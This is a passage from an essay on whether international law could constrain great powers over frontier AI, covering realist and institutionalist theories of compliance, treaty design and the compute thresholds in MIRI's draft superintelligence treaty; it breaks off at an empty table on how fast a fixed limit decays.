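Hans Morgenthau, a German lawyer who became a leading realist in American political science, asked in his 1929 doctoral thesis why courts fail to settle some conflicts between states. He distinguished disputes, which are claims a lawyer can state, such as who owns an island, from tensions, which are conflicts over the distribution of power itself. Courts apply existing law, which tends to protect the existing distribution, so a state that wants to overturn it has little to gain from litigation. In *Politics Among Nations* (1948), he added that a dispute may stand in for a tension, in which case both governments treat a minor claim as a trial of strength and keep it away from judges.

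Lauterpacht showed that a court could decide any dispute. Morgenthau could accept this and still doubt that the decision would end the conflict. If the United States and China disagreed about the size of one training run, a panel of engineers could probably measure it. But if both governments saw the case as part of a contest over who will lead in AI, the loser would have a strong reason to reject the measurement.

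The most systematic version of the argument comes from Goldsmith and Posner (2005), in *The Limits of International Law*. They contended that international law is a product of states pursuing their interests and does not pull them towards compliance against those interests. They sorted the behaviour that lawyers describe as compliance into four patterns, which would look roughly like this under an AI treaty:

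- Coincidence of interest: a state does what it would have done anyway. A country with no advanced chips keeps a ban on frontier training without effort.
- Coordination: states need a common standard and care little which one they choose. A shared format for reporting AI incidents would be an example.
- Coercion: a strong state forces a weaker one to comply. A small country closes a data centre because Washington threatens to cut off its supply of chips.
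- Cooperation: each state would gain by cheating once, but holds back because the others would retaliate.

A limit on frontier AI that bound both the United States and China would depend mostly on cooperation. Posner and Sykes argue in *Economic Foundations of International Law* that international law has to be self-enforcing because there is no world government. Each state must believe that the others will retaliate if it breaks an agreement.

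The standard repeated-game model shows when that belief is enough. Suppose that in each period two governments score 3 apiece if both hold back and 1 apiece if both race, while a government that races alone scores 5 and its rival 0. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a government gives to the next period relative to the present one. If both hold back for ever, each government's total is 3/(1 − δ). If one races first and its rival then races for ever in response, the first government scores 5 once and 1 in every later period, for a total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Holding back is therefore at least as good when δ is 1/2 or more. If the rival needs two periods to notice the cheating, the cheat scores 5 twice, and the threshold rises to about 0.71. If a single period's lead would make the cheat's advantage permanent, it scores 5 in every period, and racing is better whatever the value of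 δ.

The scores are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them. Slow detection of cheating weakens an agreement, and the prospect of an irreversible lead destroys it. Many people in the AI industry expect such a lead. If they are right, the realist argument applies more strongly to frontier AI than to trade or fishing, where a cheated state can usually retaliate the following year. A lead would be worth much less than 5 if it led the state to lose control of its own system, and a government that believed this would have a reason to hold back in its own interest.

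In *The Promise of International Law*, his review of the book, Guzman (2006) accepted that states are rational and self-interested but found no theoretical reason to call international law ineffective, whether a problem involves two states or many. In his wider work he stresses reputation alongside retaliation. A government that breaks one treaty will find it harder to get good terms in the next, so signing a treaty changes what is in its interest. The claim that states comply only when it is in their interest is therefore ambiguous. If "interest" means whatever a state wanted before it signed, the claim is strong and probably false in some cases. If it also includes avoiding the retaliation and loss of reputation that would follow a breach, the claim is probably true but compatible with treaties constraining states.

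In *The Limits of International Law Fifteen Years Later*, Goldsmith and Posner judged that their book had aged well and that the idealistic view it attacked was "in shambles". Events in international politics have fit their view better than their critics'. But we can't tell from broken or abandoned treaties what the same governments would have done without those treaties.

Louis Henkin, an American law professor who had worked at the State Department, wrote the standard reply to realism in *How Nations Behave* (1968), arguing that almost all nations keep almost all of their obligations almost all of the time. Airliners cross borders and police stay out of foreign embassies every day, but newspapers report only the violations. Morgenthau had already said that states generally observe most international rules without compulsion. He thought the trouble lies with the few rules that directly affect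 their relative power.

Henkin offered no count of obligations kept and broken. Even a very high rate of compliance might mean little, because governments can choose treaties that require little of them, as the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom pointed out in 1996. His generalisation is also less reassuring for frontier AI than for embassies. Police officers have many chances to enter an embassy, and the law of diplomatic immunity survives a few violations. An AI treaty would govern only a few important decisions each year, nearly all of which would affect the relative power of the parties, and one violation might defeat the treaty's purpose.

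### Good arguments for both sides

Writers usually cite Martti Koskenniemi, a Finnish lawyer and former diplomat, for the claim that legal argument can support opposite conclusions. He is a critical legal scholar, one of a group who study the political choices inside legal reasoning. He is not a realist and does not say that state interests explain what lawyers conclude. He has also defended arguing in legal form, partly because it makes the powerful use terms that others can turn against them.

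In *From Apology to Utopia* (1989), Koskenniemi argued that international law must meet two conflicting demands. It must reflect what states do and accept, or it becomes a utopia that nobody follows. It must also be independent of what states do, or it becomes an apology for their conduct. Lawyers can attack any position for failing one demand and answer the attack by appealing to the other.

The disputed training run shows how this works. Its host says that the parties agreed to ban only runs that states in practice treat as dangerous, and that states treat runs like this one as routine. The rival answers that a safety rule that follows current practice restrains nobody. The host replies that the rival is enforcing a standard that no party accepted, and so on. Both sides argue competently, but neither has a legal argument that settles the dispute.

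A numerical limit would end this particular exchange, but Koskenniemi did not think vague wording was the main problem. Even a precise rule fits its purpose badly in some cases, like a speed limit on an empty motorway, and each mismatch gives someone a respectable argument for an exception. He also accepted that results are often predictable, because institutions develop settled preferences. A trade tribunal tends to favour trade, and an AI inspectorate staffed by safety engineers would probably lean towards caution. So even though legal argument is open-ended, these preferences limit decision-makers in practice, and whoever designs the institution strongly influences its later decisions.

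Posner, more sceptical, suggested judging President Barack Obama's foreign policies by politics and morality, because their lawfulness would always be largely "in the eyes of the beholder". That may be fair for a broad question such as whether a war is lawful, but it is much less plausible for a question such as whether a state filed a report by a treaty's deadline.

### The regress and the scorer

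Hart quotes Benjamin Hoadly, an eighteenth-century English bishop, who said that anyone with absolute authority to interpret a law is the true lawgiver, rather than the person who first wrote it. The thought behind this lends support to all three arguments, and it can be set out as a regress:

1. A rule does nothing until someone decides that it covers the case at hand.
2. Two people can decide differently, so a second rule has to say whose decision counts.
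3. Somebody has to apply the second rule too. A government may agree that a tribunal hears disputes about training runs, and deny that this dispute is about a training run.
4. A third rule can deal with that. The International Court of Justice, for example, has the power to settle disputes about its own jurisdiction. But someone must apply the third rule as well.
5. Cases do end, so the series must stop at a person or body whose decision nobody else may review.
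6. That person or body is therefore free of the rules, and its will is the real law.

Hart accepted nearly all of this in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*. He wrote that appeals have to end with somebody, who may be honestly mistaken, drunk or corrupt, and that no legal system can supply a rule to correct the breach of every rule. He denied only that the person with the final say is free to ignore the rules. In an ordinary game, the scorer must apply a scoring rule even though his ruling is final. Hart contrasted this with a game he called "scorer's discretion", in which the score is whatever the scorer says it is.

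Suppose a treaty limits the computation used in a training run and gives a panel the final say on whether a run exceeded the limit. If the panel clears a run that every meter put at ten times the limit, its ruling is final but wrong, and other governments can say so and refuse to reappoint its members. If the treaty had instead allowed the panel to stop any run it liked, they could call its choice foolish but not mistaken. The regress shows that someone has to decide in both cases, so it can't show that either panel is free to decide as it likes. That depends on whether the panel has a standard to apply.

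A body with no superior can still have such a standard. Shiner (2011), in *Hart on Judicial Discretion*, points out that the comparison with Dworkin's sergeant, who gets his orders from a lieutenant, fails for the highest courts. The Supreme Court of Canada has no court above it, yet it reasons from its own earlier decisions. Shiner also discusses the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer's idea that rules allocate power. A parent who tells a child to go out and have fun gives up almost all control, while one who sets a boundary and a time to be home keeps most of it. Negotiators who write "reasonable" into a treaty likewise give power to whoever applies it.

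Hart's answer depends on conduct as well as the text. If a scorer's wrong rulings become frequent and the players accept them, he wrote, the game has turned into scorer's discretion, even if the rulebook hasn't changed. Realists can fairly say that this happens more easily among states, where there is often no scorer and each government keeps its own score. Hart noticed that games without a scorer usually go tolerably well, because players who want to win still agree on most of the score. But people playing for pleasure have less reason to cheat than two governments that both think their survival is at stake.

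### Sceptics of an AI treaty

McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, apply several of these arguments to AI. They ask who would decide what "safe" means, given that people within one country disagree about it. They think verification would need deep access to models, data and code, which competing states would be very unlikely to grant. They expect nations to cheat when their security or prosperity is under threat, and rivals to use any American restraint to catch up. In their view, nuclear weapons were easier to control because the goal was clear and the components were scarce and hard to move.

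The question of who decides what is safe is a good one, but it also arises under national law, since without a treaty a government or a company decides. The objection about access is more serious, because inspectors would need to see things that rivals would want to hide. McBride and Thierer's argument about cheating is hard to reconcile with their main conclusion. They say that safety agreements will never bind "illiberal nations", and also that it would be foolish for the United States to "tie its own hands". If every state cheats under pressure, the United States could cheat as well, and signing would constrain it little. Their case therefore also depends on the claim that American courts, legislators and journalists would hold Washington to its word, while nobody would do the same in Beijing. That is plausible, but it means that law does constrain some powerful states.

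The US government has taken a similar line. In June 2026, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg urged governments to approach AI through "the lens of opportunity" instead of restriction, according to Prokerala's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). On 22 September, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States totally rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). He added that his government would watch the technology through the Department of Justice. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, he said of international regulation, "we won't allow that to happen". Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) connects this to his warnings that such rules could hold the country back in its race with China.

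The administration makes international commitments about AI when they protect its lead. Four days before the Shenzhen speech, the United States and nine partners, including India, Japan and Britain, signed a declaration on safeguarding sensitive technologies and supply chains, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. At home it has settled for a one-page safety accord with six companies, which IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* says creates no enforceable federal requirements.

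China has taken the opposite position in public. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reports that China does not oppose international oversight within the UN, and Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit* reports that Xi promoted a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation in 2025. A realist would say that the leading country wants to act without constraint and the challenger wants rules that slow the leader, and both governments' conduct fits that account.

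A state's refusal to sign a treaty is limited evidence for the realist case. Constitutionalists accept that states are free to withhold consent, and a refusal doesn't show whether a government that did sign would keep its word when a rule became inconvenient. The American interest is also unclear. Xinhua notes that several leaders of the US industry had recently called for a coordinated slowdown, and VOA quotes Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, urging a pause in advanced development. An election could reverse Washington's policy without any change in the balance of power, and a treaty already in force would then help one side of that domestic argument.

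### Evidence against the realist view

Realists can explain almost any case of compliance after the fact. They may say that Britain paid for the damage done by the *Alabama* because it wanted good relations with the United States. That may well be true, but realism would also have explained a refusal to pay, so it did not predict the payment. To test their theory, realists would have to state a government's interests before it acts, without counting the disadvantages that the law itself creates.

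Political scientists have tried to test across many states whether law changes what governments do. Members of the International Monetary Fund can accept a binding duty not to restrict certain international payments. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that governments that had accepted this duty were less likely to impose restrictions than those that had not. Jana von Stein replied in 2005 that the two groups already differed before acceptance, and that this accounted for most of the gap. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins then compared countries that had been similar before some of them accepted, and still found an effect. That effect is hard to reconcile with the claim that law never causes states to depart from their prior interests, although payment rules carry far lower stakes than frontier AI.

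The argument about emergencies would be weaker if leaders who claimed an emergency regularly obeyed bodies that told them to stop, as Truman did. Researchers could test Koskenniemi's claim by giving lawyers the file on a disputed training run with the countries' names removed. If most reached the same conclusion, the law would be more determinate than he claims, at least for that kind of case.

The strongest evidence against the realist case on frontier AI would be a government that wanted to finish a training run and had little fear of detection or retaliation, but stopped because its lawyers said the treaty forbade it. Outsiders might learn of this only years later, from archives or officials' memoirs. A public example could come sooner if the United States or China complied with a ruling against it, accepted a delay that reduced its lead, and got nothing in return. If they complied only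 with rulings that required no sacrifice, the realists would have been right about the two states that matter most.

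## The institutional case that treaties relocate discretion by design

Institutionalists agree with realists that states pursue their own interests, but they think the detailed terms of treaties matter more than realists allow. Governments spend years bargaining over who may inspect a site, who may interpret a clause and how a party may leave, and they would have little reason to do so if these terms made no difference. Institutionalists think the design of a treaty changes what states do without removing their choice. Much of that design settles in advance who will make which decision.

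### Obligation, precision and delegation

Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, supplied the usual vocabulary for comparing designs. They describe an international commitment by three features:

- Obligation means that a rule legally binds a state, so that others may judge its conduct by the rules, procedures and forms of argument of international law.
- Precision means that the rule defines unambiguously what it requires, permits or forbids.
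- Delegation means that third parties, such as courts or international organisations, have authority to interpret and apply the rule, to settle disputes about it and sometimes to make further rules.

Each is a matter of degree, and a treaty can score high on one and low on another. The 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water is binding and quite precise, but delegates almost nothing. The original competition rules of the European Economic Community were binding but mostly vague, and European judges and officials gradually turned them into a detailed body of law. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 was moderately precise and explicitly not binding. The understanding between Trump and Xi about humans and military AI would score low on all three.

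A treaty obligation limits a government to arguing about the text, its exceptions and the facts. Constitutionalists hope public reasons will impose the same constraint.

Precision moves judgement to the drafters. Kaplow's analysis of rules and standards was about when lawmakers decide, and Abbott and colleagues add that legislatures usually make the early decisions and courts the later ones. Between states there is often no such court, so governments interpret the vague norms that are supposed to control their own conduct. Abbott and colleagues therefore think precision matters especially in international law.

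A precise rule can constrain people less than a vague one. If motorists on a road normally drive at 50 miles an hour, a limit of 55 changes nothing, whereas a sign telling them to drive slowly might bring them down to 40. Similarly, a precise limit on training computation would have no effect if it were set above what any company plans to use.

Delegation moves judgement to an agent, and vague wording increases the agent's power. When states met in Rome in 1998 to create the International Criminal Court, American negotiators wanted to avoid a broad delegation, so they pressed for "clear, precise, and specific definitions of each offense". *The Concept of International Delegation* says that precision is a sign of high legalisation but may be a sign of low delegation. Negotiators of an AI treaty would face the same trade-off, because every number they wrote into the text would leave the inspectorate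 one less decision to make.

States cannot write everything into a treaty, however. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) compares the 1963 test ban, which ran to two or three pages, with the later START treaty on strategic nuclear weapons, which was the size of a telephone book. Detail creates loopholes, so somebody needs authority to interpret and revise the text. Many treaties provide for this without a formal amendment, which any dissatisfied party could refuse to ratify. The International Monetary Fund's founding agreement, for example, lets the Fund's governing body interpret it. In 1952, that body used this power to settle whether a member's access to loans could depend on its economic performance, a question of great political importance to borrowers.

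Agents also develop interests of their own. Abbott and colleagues expect states to control them, with varying success, through surveillance and conditions on their authority. They do not claim that more legalisation is always better. They define legalisation by the features of rules and procedures and leave its effects for separate study. Their scheme can therefore show where a treaty places a decision, but not whether the decision is good or whether governments obey it.

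### Why states write their own exits

The American diplomat George Kennan wrote in 1951 that international relations needed diplomacy to ease change, and that law would be a "legal straitjacket". Koremenos (2016), in *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, compared this view with a random sample of registered treaties on economics, the environment, human rights and security. She found that 19 per cent had an escape clause, which typically lets a party set aside an obligation while staying in the treaty, and 70 per cent had a withdrawal clause. Only 13 agreements, around 6 per cent, had no escape clause, no withdrawal clause and no limit on their duration.

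These figures are puzzling if a promise is more credible the more firmly it binds a government. Koremenos explains them as insurance for governments, which do not know how a bargain will turn out and may refuse to sign if they fear being trapped in a bad deal. *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos 2005) uses a formal model to predict that states will choose a fixed term more often when they are more uncertain and more averse to risk, and less often when the fixed term is more burdensome. The predictions held up in a random sample of agreements.

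Frontier AI involves extreme uncertainty, so her theory predicts that any treaty on it will have a short duration or give states several ways out. Within a few years, a limit on training could look unnecessary because safety methods had improved, or far too lax because small models had become dangerous.

Flexibility clauses return discretion to governments, but with conditions. A government that signs a five-year treaty with no other exit cannot lawfully leave until the term ends, when it is again free to choose. If a party needs the others' approval to use an escape clause, the others decide. Koremenos argues that details like these, along with notice periods, prevent governments from abusing the flexibility, and she rejects Guzman's description of such clauses as "softening" mechanisms.

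An escape clause works less well as insurance when a temporary escape has permanent results. A government that invokes one in a trade agreement can raise a tariff for two years and then lower it, but a government that uses one to finish a forbidden training run still has the model afterwards. So for frontier AI, the approval requirement matters more than how long the escape lasts.

Her figures also suggest which decisions governments give up most readily. In *(Re)discovering the continent*, the opening chapter of the same book, Koremenos reports that 63 per cent of the disarmament agreements in her sample formally involve international organisations in monitoring. Almost half of the economic and human rights agreements have formal provisions for punishment, but a much smaller share of the security agreements do. If an AI treaty followed this pattern, international inspectors would monitor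 data centres, but governments would still decide how to respond to what they found.

### Compliance through reports and argument

Chayes and Chayes, who had both served in American administrations, thought that governments seldom break treaties on purpose. They assumed that officials tend to follow a rule once it exists. Recalculating the national interest every week takes a lot of work, and an official who recommends an outright violation has to persuade many colleagues. They admitted that nobody could prove this tendency by counting cases. Iraq invaded Iran and Kuwait but consistently respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, and there is no obvious way to weigh the invasions against the respected borders. They adopted the assumption because it directed attention to what officials who run treaties do.

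Chayes and Chayes usually blamed noncompliance on unclear treaty wording, a lack of administrative capacity, or the time it takes to change an economy. The 1987 Montreal Protocol required its members to report their consumption of ozone-destroying chemicals. Four years later, only about half had fully done so. An expert group found that most of the others were developing countries that could not collect the data without technical help. The treaty's secretariat and members worked to provide that help, with some success. Penalties would have achieved little. Many governments that joined an AI treaty would probably have the same trouble reporting on the chips in their territory.

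Where the wording is unclear and no court has jurisdiction, the parties argue, often in front of a wider public, and the argument can clarify the rule. The 1972 treaty on anti-ballistic missiles required each side to put early-warning radars at the edge of its territory, facing outwards. The Soviet Union built one near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border and facing across its own territory, and claimed that it was for tracking objects in space. The United States stayed in the treaty, but complained for years and made progress on other arms agreements conditional on a solution. The Soviet government eventually admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar. This is good evidence that argument backed by something the other side wants can change a great power's conduct. It is less encouraging for AI, because the radar could still be removed after years of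 talks, but a training run would have finished by then.

Argument also works poorly when one side cannot see the other's reasons. The Reagan administration wanted to develop missile defences in space, and the same 1972 treaty prohibited tests of their "components". The administration set up a legal unit in the Defense Department to check each proposed test against detailed internal rules. Chayes and Chayes report that the unit applied the rules conscientiously, but they were secret, no Soviet lawyer had approved them, and Washington would probably not have accepted Soviet tests cleared in the same way. The treaty constrained the programme because engineers had to design tests that the lawyers would approve, but the Pentagon still decided what counted as a component. An American or Chinese ministry could clear training runs just as conscientiously, using criteria that nobody abroad could read.

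### The objection that treaties are shallow

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that states usually comply with treaties and that enforcement is rare, but denied that enforcement is therefore unimportant. They imagined a school board member who has cut orchestra rehearsals by 75 per cent. She counts the mistakes at concerts, finds no more than in a district that kept its rehearsals, and concludes that rehearsing is a waste of money. She overlooks the possibility that the orchestras switched to easier music. Governments choose treaties in a similar way, avoiding those they expect to comply with poorly.

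To account for difficulty, they define the depth of a treaty as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. They then model two countries that start with tariffs of 100 per cent and agree to cut them. As the cut gets larger, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from cooperating, so the threatened punishment has to grow too. With their numbers, the threat of two periods of retaliation can sustain a cut of 5 per cent, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

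Their examples undercut the reassurance some people take from the record of arms control. SALT II, a 1979 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50 to 70 per cent. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s required much more, and governments broke it deliberately. The American aircraft carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* displaced about 36,000 tons against a limit of 33,000, and Japan cheated more systematically. In trade, enforcement grew stronger as the rules became more demanding. The old trading system authorised retaliation only once, while the World Trade Organization, which replaced it in 1995, authorises retaliation automatically unless the offender withdraws the measure or provides compensation.

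The objection applies directly to frontier AI. A treaty that stopped the United States and China from training the models they most want would be very deep, so a good record of compliance with shallow treaties is little evidence that they would keep it. Compliance would be excellent if a treaty only wrote down the leading companies' existing plans, but such a treaty would make nobody safer.

Chayes and Chayes had already given one possible answer, that treaties often start shallow and deepen as the parties gain experience. The ozone convention of 1985 required no cuts at all. The 1987 Montreal Protocol then required governments to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals, and by 1990 they had agreed to eliminate them by the end of the century. Downs and colleagues cite economists who found that the protocol mostly recorded cuts that polluters were already willing to make. That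 may be right for the 1987 cuts, but it does not cover the later commitments. But the protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it, so its success does not show that a treaty can deepen without pressure.

Downs and colleagues concede that some deep agreements have little formal enforcement. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles eliminated a whole class of weapons, and START cut strategic delivery vehicles by about 30 per cent and warheads by 40. They doubt that these treaties were as deep as they look, because the Soviet system that would have kept the weapons was disappearing. This argument is convincing for START, which the American and Soviet presidents signed five months before the Soviet Union dissolved, but less so for the 1987 treaty. Their measure of depth also shares a weakness with realist explanations, because a critic can call almost any successful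 agreement shallow afterwards.

*Flexibility in International Agreements* warns that one risk of treaty-making is a drift towards terms that suit the most reluctant state. Flexibility, such as a right to leave, could reduce that risk, because a government might accept a strict limit on training if it knew that it could leave, and refuse the same limit if it could not. The commitment would then be strict on paper, but how far it constrained the government would depend on how hard it was to leave.

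These answers defend some versions of the institutional case but not all. Downs and colleagues have a strong argument against relying on reports and persuasion alone, but it is weaker against Koremenos, who also expects states to centralise punishment when each has a strong incentive to cheat. Enforcement is part of a treaty's design, and a deep AI treaty would need a lot of it.

### A rule and a council compared

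Suppose now that the parties have the means to stop a run. They must still choose between a fixed rule, which leaves the judgement to the drafters, and a political council, which judges each case as it arises. The following figures are invented and only illustrate the trade-off.

Of 100 training runs, 5 are dangerous. Each dangerous run that goes ahead adds 100 units of loss, and each blocked safe run adds 1. The rule uses a measurable proxy for danger, such as the amount of computation. It allows 1 dangerous run and blocks 19 safe ones, for a loss of 100 + 19 = 119. The council sees more of the context and blocks only 5 safe runs, but lobbying and alliances lead it to allow 2 dangerous ones, for a loss of 200 + 5 = 205. The rule has the lower loss here, even though it blocks almost four times as many safe runs.

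The council would do better than the rule if missing a dangerous run were less than 14 times as harmful as blocking a safe one. The ranking also depends on how well the compute threshold identifies dangerous runs, which gets worse as developers learn to get more from the same computation. Once the rule misses 3 dangerous runs, its loss is 300 + 19 = 319, and the council does better however harmful a missed run is.

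A treaty can also combine the two, and the result depends heavily on which way the council's discretion runs. Suppose that the council makes mistakes at the same rates as before, whatever the rule has decided. It then fails to recognise 2 in 5 dangerous runs and objects to 1 in 19 safe ones. The expected losses are:

| Arrangement | Loss while the proxy works | Loss after it decays |
|---|---|---|
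| Rule alone | 119 | 319 |
| Council alone | 205 | 205 |
| Rule, and the council may stop further runs | 63 | 143 |
| Rule, and the council may release blocked runs | 261 | 381 |

A council that can only add prohibitions blocks some of the dangerous runs that the rule allows, but it also blocks about 4 more safe runs. A council that can only grant exemptions frees nearly all the safe runs, but it also frees some dangerous ones, and the combination does worse than either body alone. Governments would probably find the exempting council easier to accept, since each would have a chance to get its own companies exempted.

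The independence assumption makes the combinations look better than they are, because a run that the rule misses may also be hard for a council to recognise. The figures also omit the time a council takes and the possibility that its members become more partisan as AI becomes more valuable. The example still shows why a choice between rules and judgement made at signing should not be permanent, and why the body that updates the proxy may matter as much as the one that decides cases.

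### A narrow core with national discretion around it

In July 2026, the ICT4Peace Foundation in Geneva published a proposal that divides up discretion quite explicitly. Stauffacher (2026), in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, argues that attempts to govern AI as a whole fail because they do not separate the few matters that need a binding global agreement from the many that don't. He recommends three layers:

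- A narrow binding core would deal with loss of human control over the most advanced systems and with the use of advanced AI for biological, cyber or military harm.
- Voluntary technical cooperation would cover shared methods of evaluation, common formats for incident reports and standards for documenting models.
- Governments would keep full discretion over everything else, including how companies deploy AI, what content is lawful, data policy and industrial strategy.

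Stauffacher models his proposal on the response to the 2008 financial crisis. Governments agreed on extra requirements for banks whose failure would endanger the global system and left the rest of banking supervision to each country. Regulators identify those banks by combining figures, such as size, with judgement about, for example, how easily another bank could take over their work. He would identify AI systems in a similar way. The core would apply to a system trained with somewhere between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ floating-point operations, a measure of computation, if it had also shown capability well beyond the previous state of the art.

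The capability test would leave much more room for argument than the computation test, because someone has to decide what counts as "well beyond". Stauffacher asks the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to review the threshold at fixed intervals, but he names nobody to decide whether a particular model meets it. Governments would keep control of the threshold if the panel's reviews were only advice. If the reviews were binding, scientists would decide when states' legal duties begin, and governments would take a much closer interest in who sat on the panel. A small model with alarming abilities would also fall outside the core until someone lowered the computation figure, since a system must meet both tests.

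States would also dispute the boundary between the layers. A government ordered to stop a training run could call the matter industrial strategy, which the treaty leaves to it, while its rivals insisted that it was loss of control. Military use is harder still, because the binding core covers it and states are least willing to give up discretion there. Someone would need authority to decide which layer a case belonged to, and that authority would matter more than most of the powers that Stauffacher assigns.

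He argues for a narrow core on the grounds that governments will more readily give up a few decisions if they know they will keep the others. He adds that most countries will accept it only in exchange for access to AI, as the nuclear non-proliferation treaty paired restrictions with a promise to share peaceful technology. He concedes that many developing countries think the nuclear powers have not kept that promise. Access gives countries that lack frontier models a persuasive reason to join, but it gives the United States and China, which already have them, much less reason. Without those two, a narrow core would relocate very little discretion.

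### How the institutional case could fail

The tests Koremenos reports mostly show that treaty design fits the problems states face. This suggests governments believe design matters, but they could be wrong. The institutional case would be much weaker if a comparison of similar treaties found that states used escape clauses for political convenience just as often when they needed approval to use them as when they did not.

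A treaty has really moved a decision to an international body only if that body sometimes decides against the wishes of its most powerful members and its decisions have some effect. If the body's findings over many years nearly always matched what its largest funders wanted, even when the evidence supported a different conclusion, the treaty would have moved the decision only formally, and the same governments would still be making it. An AI inspectorate could face this test early, the first time its engineers had reason to report an American or Chinese laboratory and the laboratory's government asked them to wait.

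## Whether a threshold can be written that applies itself

Negotiators who doubt that an international body would ever rule against the United States or China might try to remove the need for a ruling by replacing the word "dangerous" with an amount of computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) prefers numerical caps because they are common in international agreements and prevent disputes over vague wording, according to the commentary to its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. MIRI's researchers would rather have limited training by what the finished model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training starts. Developers do know roughly how much computation they are about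 to use, so the draft caps computation, which is only a proxy for the danger.

### The limits in MIRI's draft and who may change them

The draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need permission and monitoring, and smaller runs need neither. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3×10²⁴ FLOP to train. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take a week to reach 10²² and two years to reach 10²⁴. The draft sets a separate limit of 10²³ on further training of models that already exist when the treaty begins, because many of them are freely available and nobody can withdraw them.

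The draft's main prohibition depends on these numerical limits. It forbids states to build artificial superintelligence, defined as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test a model for that capability, so the draft adds that unauthorised development beyond the limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". If reliable records showed a run of 3×10²⁴ FLOP with no exemption, two honest officials with opposed national interests would both have to call it forbidden, so the limit removes discretion over that run.

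Runs near the threshold are harder to classify. The drafters anticipated that a company might use less precise arithmetic and claim a lower total, so they count such runs by whichever method gives the higher total. But their definitions do not cover how to add up successive runs on the same model. A company could train a model with 9×10²³ FLOP and then improve it in five rounds of 9×10²² each. The total would be 1.35×10²⁴, although no single run had crossed a limit. An annex could settle this case, but someone would have to write it and then address the next workaround.

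Two bodies would run the treaty. The Executive Council, which begins with only the United States and China, decides by consensus. The Coalition Technical Body does the daily work under a Director-General appointed by the Council, and it proposes changes to the limits. Each Council member can veto the Technical Body's decisions. If waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General can change a limit at once, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. The draft does not exempt emergency changes from the general veto, so a Council member could arguably cancel one on the first day.

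The draft cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed for training by a factor of about 7.2. If researchers made a comparable discovery, the Director-General might lower the ban threshold from 10²⁴ to about 1.4×10²³. If American companies were planning runs of 5×10²³, Washington could withhold its approval, and the old threshold would return within a month. China would still have some recourse, because inspectors from either country can refuse permission for any run above 10²². The two governments would then argue over individual permits instead of the threshold. Runs below 10²² don't need a permit, so China would have no recourse there.

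### How quickly a fixed limit decays

If better algorithms and data cut the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of *g* each year, a limit that starts at *L* has to fall to *L*/*g*ᵗ after *t* years to keep stopping models with that capability. Under the draft's assumption that *g* is about 3, the limit would have to fall by a factor of 27 over three years, from 10²⁴ to about 3.7×10²² FLOP.

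If *g* is 6, the factor is 216 and the limit becomes about 4.6×10²¹, less than half the level at which monitoring begins. Anyone could then train a model as capable as the ones the treaty originally banned, without asking permission or telling anybody. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that the draft leaves unmonitored, could train such a model in about three and a half days. The maximum size of an unmonitored cluster would have to shrink along with the training limit, eventually to less than a single chip.

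The sixfold figure comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, in which Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. They measured how much capability rises with computation in three families of Meta's Llama models, each with a constant training recipe. They credited the rest of the improvement in leading models to better algorithms and data. Their central estimate was sixfold, but results from the three families ranged from no yearly saving to a fiftyfold one.

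A newer estimate, from Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), is lower, at about 2.5-fold a year with a range of roughly 1.5 to 7.5. It pools four earlier results and gives half the weight to the cost of running models, which matters less for a limit on training. Of the four sources, the one that measures the training of language models most directly implies about 2.7-fold a year. The lowest implies 9 per cent a year, because it counts only innovations that help equally at every scale.

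Differences in compute scale may explain much of this disagreement. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that algorithmic progress at about 10¹⁶ FLOP could have been as little as twentyfold over a decade, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold for the whole field. If that pattern holds, a low compute limit becomes outdated more slowly than a high one. This would help MIRI's draft somewhat, although even its monitoring threshold is a million times higher than 10¹⁶ FLOP.

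At the other extreme, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least computation anyone has used to match an existing level of capability. The figure of 60 depends on weights that the paper calls subjective. Some of the saving probably comes from training small models on the output of larger ones, which requires no new algorithm. A treaty would have to allow for this saving too, because the larger models would still exist. Between these extremes, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, puts the yearly saving at several-fold and possibly tenfold or more.

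| Yearly fall in computation needed | Where a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP must stand after three years | Years until it reaches the monitoring line |
|---|---|---|
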